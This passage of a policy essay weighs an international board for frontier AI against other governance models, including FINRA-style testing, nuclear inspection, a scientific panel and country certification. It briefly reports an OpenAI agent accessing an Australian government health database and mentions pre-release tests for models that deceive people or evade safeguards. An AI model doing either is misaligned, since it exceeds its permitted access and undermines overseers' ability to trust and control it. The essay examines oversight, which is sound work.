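Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the list. Britain, France and Japan then signed a different text in Paris on 9 November, together with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Eleven of the FSB's 24 jurisdictions had signed at least one of the two documents, counting only the original signatories in September. That would be a respectable start for a new board, but the missing jurisdictions include the United States and China, which matter most, as well as India and South Korea.

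Nine companies also signed in Paris, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to building ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods and early warnings. They were even more cautious than the September group about a new institution, and agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

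Some American companies appear more willing to cooperate abroad than their government is. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Companies can sign a declaration without the US government's permission, but they must still obey its orders.

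### A board without the United States

Carney could start with the countries that are willing, much as the United States and Britain did with bank capital rules. In January 1987, after wider talks had made slow progress, American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal for measuring bank capital. Japanese banks held much less capital than the proposal required, but they wanted to do business in New York and London. Japan joined the negotiations, and the Basel Committee agreed on a common minimum the following year.

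The United States and Britain could set terms in 1987 because foreign banks needed access to their markets. Host countries still use that power. In 2012 Deutsche Bank reorganised its American business so that its main holding company there would escape new capital requirements. Two years later the Federal Reserve ordered foreign banks with at least $50bn of assets in American subsidiaries to put those subsidiaries under a single American holding company, which had to meet American capital rules. The Federal Reserve didn't need Germany's consent, because the subsidiaries were in its own jurisdiction.

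The EU can do part of this with AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Foreign providers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. If Canada, Britain and Japan adopted similar rules, developers would have a strong commercial reason to produce the test reports they all wanted.

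A developer would have less reason to delay a launch outside the board's member countries. Suppose a new model would earn its American developer $1bn in its first month, including $250m from the board's members, and the members' tests take a month. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost the developer $1bn, while delaying it only in member countries would cost $250m. The developer would probably delay it only in member countries. The members would then have the tested model in their own markets, but criminals elsewhere could use the untested version against them.

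A foreign bank's American subsidiary has offices and capital that the Federal Reserve can supervise, but an AI developer may have only customers in the countries that use its model. The developer can also withhold the model from those countries. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, citing uncertainty about regulation. Canada's banks want American models sooner, so Ottawa would struggle to make a credible threat to block those models.

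Governments are large customers too. They could agree to buy only models that an independent institute had tested, and could ask suppliers for notice before any withdrawal. A promise of notice would help little if an American order forced the withdrawal. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, a reply to questions from Dutch members of parliament, Aerdts (2026) confirmed on behalf of the cabinet that Europeans had lost access to two Anthropic models in June purely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say or right of appeal.

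Buying from several suppliers would help more. Four days after the withdrawal, Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the Dutch government take the lead with European partners in developing the computing power, research and talent to build their own frontier models. That would take years and is more industrial policy than safety policy, but countries with a good alternative would lose less by refusing an unsafe American model.

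The members would also have capable testers in the British and Singaporean institutes. But American export controls could suddenly cut off the institutes' access to a model, since an order like the one in June would presumably cover their staff too.

The members' most powerful tool, their control over chipmaking equipment, is also the hardest to use. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese and German firms supply other essential equipment. Holland High Tech's *Government launches international AI strategy* (2026) presents the Dutch chip industry as a reason the Netherlands can lead on responsible AI alongside like-minded countries, but it does not propose withholding machines from anyone.

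Withholding ASML's chipmaking machines from the United States would make little sense. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the effect would take years to reach developers. Most of the advanced chips they use come from Taiwan, whose factories would be affected first, and ASML depends on American components. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but under American pressure, and Beijing sees the policy as an attempt to hold China back. Equipment controls can only slow a country's industry as a whole, so they can't target one careless developer.

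Sharing warnings requires far less power. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A country that discovers such an intrusion can tell other members how it happened, and they can check their own systems that day. This requires no permission from Washington or Beijing, because the evidence is on the victim's computers.

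If neither the United States nor China joined, the board's members could not inspect an unreleased American or Chinese model without the developer's cooperation. They also could not stop a training run in California, prevent a sudden withdrawal or make the two governments warn each other. The board would help members prepare for the worst failures and apply some commercial pressure, but it would do little to prevent those failures, because the safeguards against them have to work before release.

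The board would also be exposed to American retaliation. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American technology companies. Carney's government dropped the tax within days. If the board tried to restrict American models, its members could face similar retaliation, and each would have to decide how much trade to risk.

Canada has not committed to leading such a group. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, said in September that he had met his foreign counterparts after Carney spoke to other leaders about the board. When asked whether Canada was taking a leading role, he talked about domestic matters instead, according to BNN Bloomberg.

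Britain may be a more willing sponsor. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and on 12 November his government agreed with Norway to cooperate on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The G20 created the FSB, so it would be a natural place to launch a similar body. But the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Burnham could put the board on the agenda but could not create it there without American agreement. A coalition outside the G20 could start sooner and let the two host states join later.

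### What governments would keep secret

Bank supervisors routinely share information that could destroy a bank if it leaked, such as the draft plans for the failure of Credit Suisse. But other supervisors can do little with such a plan except prepare for the bank to fail.

Information about AI can be directly useful to the government that receives it. That government could use a report of a flaw that a model found in widely used software to plan an attack, and it could follow a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards to do the same.

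Governments already keep some of these findings for themselves. American officials have a formal process for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw to its maker or save it for intelligence work. Since 2021 China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, which gives the state early knowledge of them. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, used a technique stolen from the US National Security Agency. A board's members would know that another member might exploit what they shared or fail to protect it.

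Some of the material a board needs is less sensitive, however. The table shows a suggested way the board could divide the material. No government has adopted such a scheme.

| Information | Damage if it leaks | Who might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| That an incident occurred, and its general cause | Embarrassment and lawsuits | All members |
| Test questions | Developers could train models to pass | Testing institutes |
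| An unrepaired software flaw | Criminals or states could use it at once | The software's maker, then affected operators |
| A way around a model's safeguards | Users could obtain dangerous help | The developer and a few testers |
| Model weights | Anyone with enough computing power could run the model | Nobody outside the developer's secure systems |

The ban on sharing weights would still allow some testing, because testers can put questions to a model while it stays on the developer's computers. The international network of testing institutes avoided the problem in its first two joint exercises by using openly available models. A board could also delay its full report on a software flaw until the maker had fixed it, as security researchers often do.

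Even friendly governments have set narrow limits on what they will disclose. The Paris signatories agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, though in a common format and a shared public repository (Government.nl). That would help researchers compare methods, but governments are most likely to classify the findings that would best justify delaying a release. The other members would have to take the host's word that a model was safe. Bank supervisors often rely on a foreign colleague's judgement too, but they can check it against audited accounts and market prices.

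### Countries outside the club

Although a small board would be easier to trust with secrets, it would be harder to defend as fair to the countries left out. Critics of the FSB complain that its members set standards for countries that have no vote, and that these countries can be badly hurt by rules they didn't write. After governments tightened controls on money laundering, large international banks stopped handling payments for many banks in the Caribbean and the Pacific because the profits no longer justified the risk. Several banks in Belize lost their American partners in 2015 and 2016, which made it harder for their customers to send and receive money abroad. The FSB began coordinating a response in 2015, after much of the damage had occurred.

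The FSB set up six regional consultative groups in 2011, and they remain its answer to the complaint. Each group has one co-chair from an FSB member and one from a non-member country. Officials use the meetings to discuss local weaknesses and comment on the FSB's work before it is final. The groups have probably made the FSB's standards easier to apply, but non-member countries still can't block a standard they object to, while members can.

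Smaller states have an even stronger case on AI than in finance. The worst financial dangers came mostly from countries with large banks, and those countries were in the FSB, but an AI model released in one country may harm people in any other. The joint tests found that safeguards also vary with language, so a model that seems safe in English may be less safe for people whose language nobody tested. A country with no AI developer may still come to depend on foreign models for its hospitals and tax office.

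These governments want a say in how AI is governed. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's September debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, and equitable access was among the main themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In July, all UN members had gathered for their first dedicated meeting on AI governance (European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). In 2024, the UN secretary-general's advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

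The September signatories, who included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Moldova, asked for countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. A technology stability board could provide this more easily than it could give every country a vote. A testing institute in Nairobi or Singapore could test models in its region's languages and report to neighbours that can't afford their own institute. Those neighbours could share a seat on the board, as campaigners once proposed for the FSB, and every country could receive warnings, even without a seat.

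Developing countries are unlikely to be satisfied with being consulted if they don't also get access to the best models. China already promises them equal rights and a larger voice, and that promise would become more attractive if a board of rich democracies asked them to accept its standards while American companies withheld those models.

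## Would another institution be a better model?

The FSB is one of several institutions that people now want to copy for AI. Since June 2026, the head of Google's AI laboratory has proposed a body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, the president of the European Central Bank has pointed to nuclear weapons agreements, and the UN secretary-general has asked governments for a global framework on AI risk. An older plan would certify countries, as aviation authorities do, and restrict trade with those that fail.

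Two surveys from 2023 sort institutions by what they do, which makes these proposals easier to compare. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four types: a commission to establish what experts agree on, an organisation to set standards and help countries meet them, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, found seven models in the literature, including bodies that enforce restrictions and bodies that respond to emergencies.

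Governments have since created some of this. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, and a network of national institutes tests models jointly. But apart from the EU, which has powers over companies in its own market, no international body can inspect a developer, penalise a state or order a model to be taken offline.

### An industry regulator under public supervision

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, asked the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, uses as its model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of stockbrokers that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

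The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class. The developer would hand the model over up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets round its safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be offered in the American market. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

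The testing Hassabis proposes is much closer to the technology than anything the FSB does. His testers would have a month to examine the model itself, while FSB reviewers spend nine months or more on a thematic review of what governments have done.

The plan quickly found powerful supporters. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Hassabis said he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On 15 September, the day after Carney's interview, OpenAI said it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, according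 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Trump administration has since left open the possibility of such a body.

The three companies started from different positions on who should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model. Anthropic's plan, which followed eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release. Hassabis's body would begin near OpenAI's position and move towards Anthropic's. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory.

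The companies would pay for most of the body, so it might go easy on them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that graded their bonds. FINRA's record gives some reason to worry. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. Kahn reported that a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

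The three researchers suggested that companies pay only for shared testing equipment, and that other sources fund the people who define what counts as safe. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a subtler one would remain because most people who know how to test a frontier model work for companies that build them.

Industry bodies can be strict when companies suffer for one another's mistakes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives each a confidential grade. The operators knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, and a public regulator with real powers backed the institute. AI developers have a similar reason to fear one another's accidents, but they are racing each other, whereas most electricity companies in 1979 had regional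 monopolies and could share what they knew without losing customers.

This is also why the plan has an antitrust problem. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had objected to Anthropic's request for a waiver, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which might spare a smaller company like Cohere, but a body financed by Cohere's largest competitors would decide where the frontier begins.

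American courts have ruled on similar arrangements in finance. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to a Texas dealer without telling him why or giving him a hearing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it let exchanges fix their members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. So rivals have the most protection from antitrust suits when a public agency actively oversees their agreements. The SEC's authority covers securities, so an AI body would probably need a new law to get the same protection. Joint safety tests might survive a lawsuit without one, but a coordinated slowdown would be much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

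For Carney's purposes, the plan's main weakness is that it is American. If the tests were strict, other countries might rely on them, as many rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. Kahn made this comparison but noted that a government could still build a dangerous military model that never went on sale in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. A global FINRA would avoid that objection, but there is no global SEC to supervise it.

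### Inspection on the nuclear pattern

Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, spoke in Venice on 17 June 2026 about the danger that AI might set off a financial crisis. The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) reported that she called for global governance modelled on Cold War non-proliferation agreements, but did not quote her on that point. It did quote her saying "We cannot stop artificial intelligence", which fits awkwardly with a system designed to stop a technology from spreading.

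Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon and one of eight candidates for UN secretary-general, told the news agency AFP in September that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons and that this required an agreement between the United States and China. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of the interview, noted her close ties to Trump, whom she calls a good friend.

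Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors weigh it, seal it, film it and take samples. The agency aims to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for a country's first bomb. If a government breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

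The inspectors can do this because a bomb requires a rare material that is hard to make. The closest equivalent for AI is a large number of advanced chips. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), worked out how inspectors might use them. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would check that the snapshots on a sample of chips matched the record. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

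Such a system could show that a developer had trained a large model without declaring it, but not whether the model was dangerous. It would also miss more models as developers learned to train equally capable ones with less computation. A finished model is also harder to track than plutonium, because somebody can copy it onto a few hard drives and leave the original where inspectors expect to find it.

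The treaty's politics are discouraging too. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reported that disputes over Iran kept the treaty's five-yearly conference from agreeing on a document in May. It was the third conference in a row to end without one. The treaty itself has been more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, and every other country is supposed to forgo nuclear weapons. Few developing countries would accept a similar division for AI.

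A less famous part of the nuclear system, the duty to report accidents, would be easier to copy. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the day it opened for signature. An equivalent for AI would turn Carney's suggestion about sharing lessons from incidents into an obligation, and it wouldn't require inspectors.

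### A climate panel for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has scientists assess published research and does none of its own. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later. The panel has no power to order emissions cuts.

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, written in October 2023 by Suleyman, Cuéllar, Ian Bremmer, Dario Amodei and three others, applied this design to AI. The panel would regularly assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving and what might reduce the risks, using measures that everyone accepted or helping to create such measures. It would stay out of regulation and protect companies' secrets, so that they would trust it with detailed information. Bremmer and Suleyman had already proposed such a panel alongside their stability board.

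The UN has since built a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly confirmed in February 2026. SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) said it aims to do for AI what the climate panel does for climate change. Yoshua Bengio is one of its chairs. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

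This is fast compared with climate science, where a full assessment takes five to seven years, but it is still slow for frontier AI. Access to evidence is a harder problem for the panel than speed. Climate scientists can measure ocean temperature without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence on frontier models is in the companies' own records. A panel that relies on published research will learn about a dangerous ability after the developer does.

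The panel's findings also have no set route to the people who negotiate. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Afterwards, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-led its work on safety, complained in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks. They wanted a formal link between the two before the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027 (UN India, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). In finance, the FSB provides such a link, since the officials who discuss a weakness also sit with the people who write the rules.

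António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, now wants oversight of AI as well as science. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks and to set up independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The framework could start with an agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

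The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". He did not say which institution would hold AI's makers to account. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to negotiate the framework.

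### Certifying countries

In aviation, governments can hold one another to account as well as manufacturers. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each country enforces them. It can't ground an airline, but its member countries can refuse to let one in. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' authorities meet the international standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023.

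Dario Amodei's plan also refers to aviation, but it copies a different part. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) describes mandatory outside audits and a government that can stop an unsafe model as it would stop an unsafe aircraft. This domestic regulation of companies would give the United States an AI supervisor, which a stability board needs its members to have, but it would do nothing about a country without one.

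*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, addressed that problem by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its rules met an international standard and it enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The plan left out military AI because governments would be unlikely to let foreigners examine it.

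The Financial Action Task Force, one of the plan's models, shows how much a list can add to peer review. Like the FSB, it has no treaty behind it, and its members review one another. An FSB review ends with a published report, a progress note and perhaps a letter. A country that does badly in a task force review has about a year to improve, and if it doesn't, the task force can put it on a public "grey list". Foreign banks then check customers from that country more carefully or turn them away, partly because their own regulators expect it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a study for the IMF by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, found that capital inflows fell after grey-listing by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or about $30bn for an economy of $400bn.

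The FSB has made only limited use of this kind of list. In November 2011 it named two non-members, Libya and Venezuela, as uncooperative in its checks on how regulators share information across borders.

A technology stability board could, without any new legal power, publish a list of countries that host AI developers but have no authority able to receive an incident report or halt a model. Its members could then use their national laws to require hospitals, banks and ministries to make extra checks before using a model from a listed country.

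But lists work best on countries that can't retaliate. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on a list. An AI board would be similarly tempted to spare the two countries that matter most. A list would be more useful against a smaller state that tried to attract developers or data centres with lenient rules, and such havens may become a problem if the large countries get stricter.

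The trade ban that Trager and colleagues proposed has also become harder to apply since 2023. Programmers now use AI so much that hardly any product containing software would be free of it, and a customs officer can't tell which model wrote the code in a car. Members would do better to restrict the models than the goods made with them.

Aviation also shows that countries can act in an emergency without an order from an international body. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after. The United States, where Boeing builds it, acted last, on 13 March. Countries with the necessary laws could similarly suspend an AI model in their own markets, though this would work only for models that run on the developer's servers.

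### Rivals or partners

The table compares what each institution does. "Review" means examining governments, and "inspection" means examining companies, facilities or models. The row for Hassabis's body describes a proposal.

| Model | Shared science | Standards | Review | Inspection | Sanction | Emergency action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Members' data and analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly publicity | Joint planning; members act |
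| Hassabis's standards body | Research on testing | Yes, for the US market | No | Tests before release | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are mandatory | Could coordinate a slowdown |
| Nuclear agency | Technical research | Yes, on safety | On request | Yes, of declared material | Referral to the Security Council | Warnings and assistance |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
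| Aviation system | Accident investigations | Yes | Yes | By national authorities | Loss of routes | National authorities ground aircraft |
| Financial Action Task Force | Studies of criminals' methods | Yes | Yes | No | Public lists | No |

A stability board would not compete with most of these institutions. The FSB already works alongside institutions that have powers it lacks. For example, when small banks in the Caribbean and elsewhere lost their foreign partners, the Financial Action Task Force clarified in 2016 that banks did not have to check their customers' customers. The FSB could bring together the people with the power to change that rule, though it could not change the rule itself.

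An AI board could likewise take its evidence from the UN panel and its test methods from the network of institutes. Other organisations could also run some of the services it needed. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) proposed global registers of harmful incidents and of the tests each AI system had been through, and suggested housing them in an existing neutral organisation because agreeing to create a new one would take years.

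The board would overlap most with Guterres's framework, since both would set common standards for frontier AI. If a group of about 20 governments wrote one set of standards while the whole UN negotiated another, developers could choose the easier set, and countries outside the group would have a good reason to reject the stricter one. The UN and the board could divide the work as in finance, where the G20's leaders asked for a way to let large banks fail safely, and the FSB and the Basel Committee worked out the percentages. The UN could agree on a few duties, such as testing before release and notifying others of serious incidents, and leave the board to define what counts as a test or an incident.

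An American industry body would be the most valuable partner, because it would have the models, but also the hardest to work with. The Council on Foreign Relations article pointed out that the body's findings could be national security secrets, which has never been true of a FINRA examination. If Washington classified them, a technology stability board could not coordinate the people who knew what the newest models could do, though it could still coordinate everyone else.
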